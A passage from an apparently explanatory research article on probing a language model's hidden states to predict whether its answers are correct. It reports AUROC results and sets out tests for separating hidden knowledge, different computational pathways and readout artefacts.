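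Kirin therefore had the probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet given an answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. On 1,164 further questions, those probabilities plus simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to that combination raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but this estimate was too uncertain to show a real gain.

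The probe did more than track question difficulty, since it also ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 such pairs. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text contained much of the signal.

If the readout passes this test, the next step is to apply both predictors unchanged to a new subject. A readout that had learned which topics the model tends to get wrong should lose its advantage there. A change in overall accuracy could also make the probabilities miscalibrated, so it helps to report a second result after refitting only the constants $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ on a few labelled answers.

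Finally, researchers need to change the part of the hidden state that the readout relies on, check whether the model's answers or stated confidence change as expected, and compare the results with those from random changes of the same size. Swapping values between two real questions is more informative than adding a large vector, which may produce a state that never occurs in normal use. Kirin tried several ways of using the probe's signal to make the model generate better answers, including steering along directions derived from probes, and none worked. Other methods might work, but so far there is no evidence that Ouro uses this information.

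### Three explanations of a gap

Researchers have explained gaps between readouts and outputs in three main ways, which the tests can help distinguish. One explanation is hidden knowledge, meaning that the model represents the truth better than it expresses it. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they found to different prediction pathways, meaning that the probe and the output draw on different computations and each works better on some questions. A gap may also be an artefact of the readout, which may have learned the model's overall accuracy or each topic's difficulty from its training labels, or may have a scale that happens to suit the test.

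| | Hidden knowledge | Different pathways | Readout artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the readout to the output | Helps | Helps | Doesn't help with equal labels and a full baseline |
| Adding the output to the readout | Helps little | Helps | Often helps |
| New subjects | Gain should remain | Gain may remain | Gain should disappear |
| Changing the hidden state | Should affect behaviour that depends on the truth | May affect some kinds of answer only | No specific effect |

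The second row follows from what each explanation implies about the output. If the output distorts something the model represents accurately, it should add little to a probe that reads that representation. If the output and the probe draw on different pathways, combining them should work better than using either alone. Liu and colleagues' finding that averages often beat the probe alone fits the different-pathways explanation better. It isn't decisive, because an imperfect probe could miss some of the hidden knowledge that reaches the output.

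The first two explanations can also both be true, depending on what counts as knowledge. Information on a pathway that never reaches the output could count as hidden knowledge under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, but it would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that the model use it.
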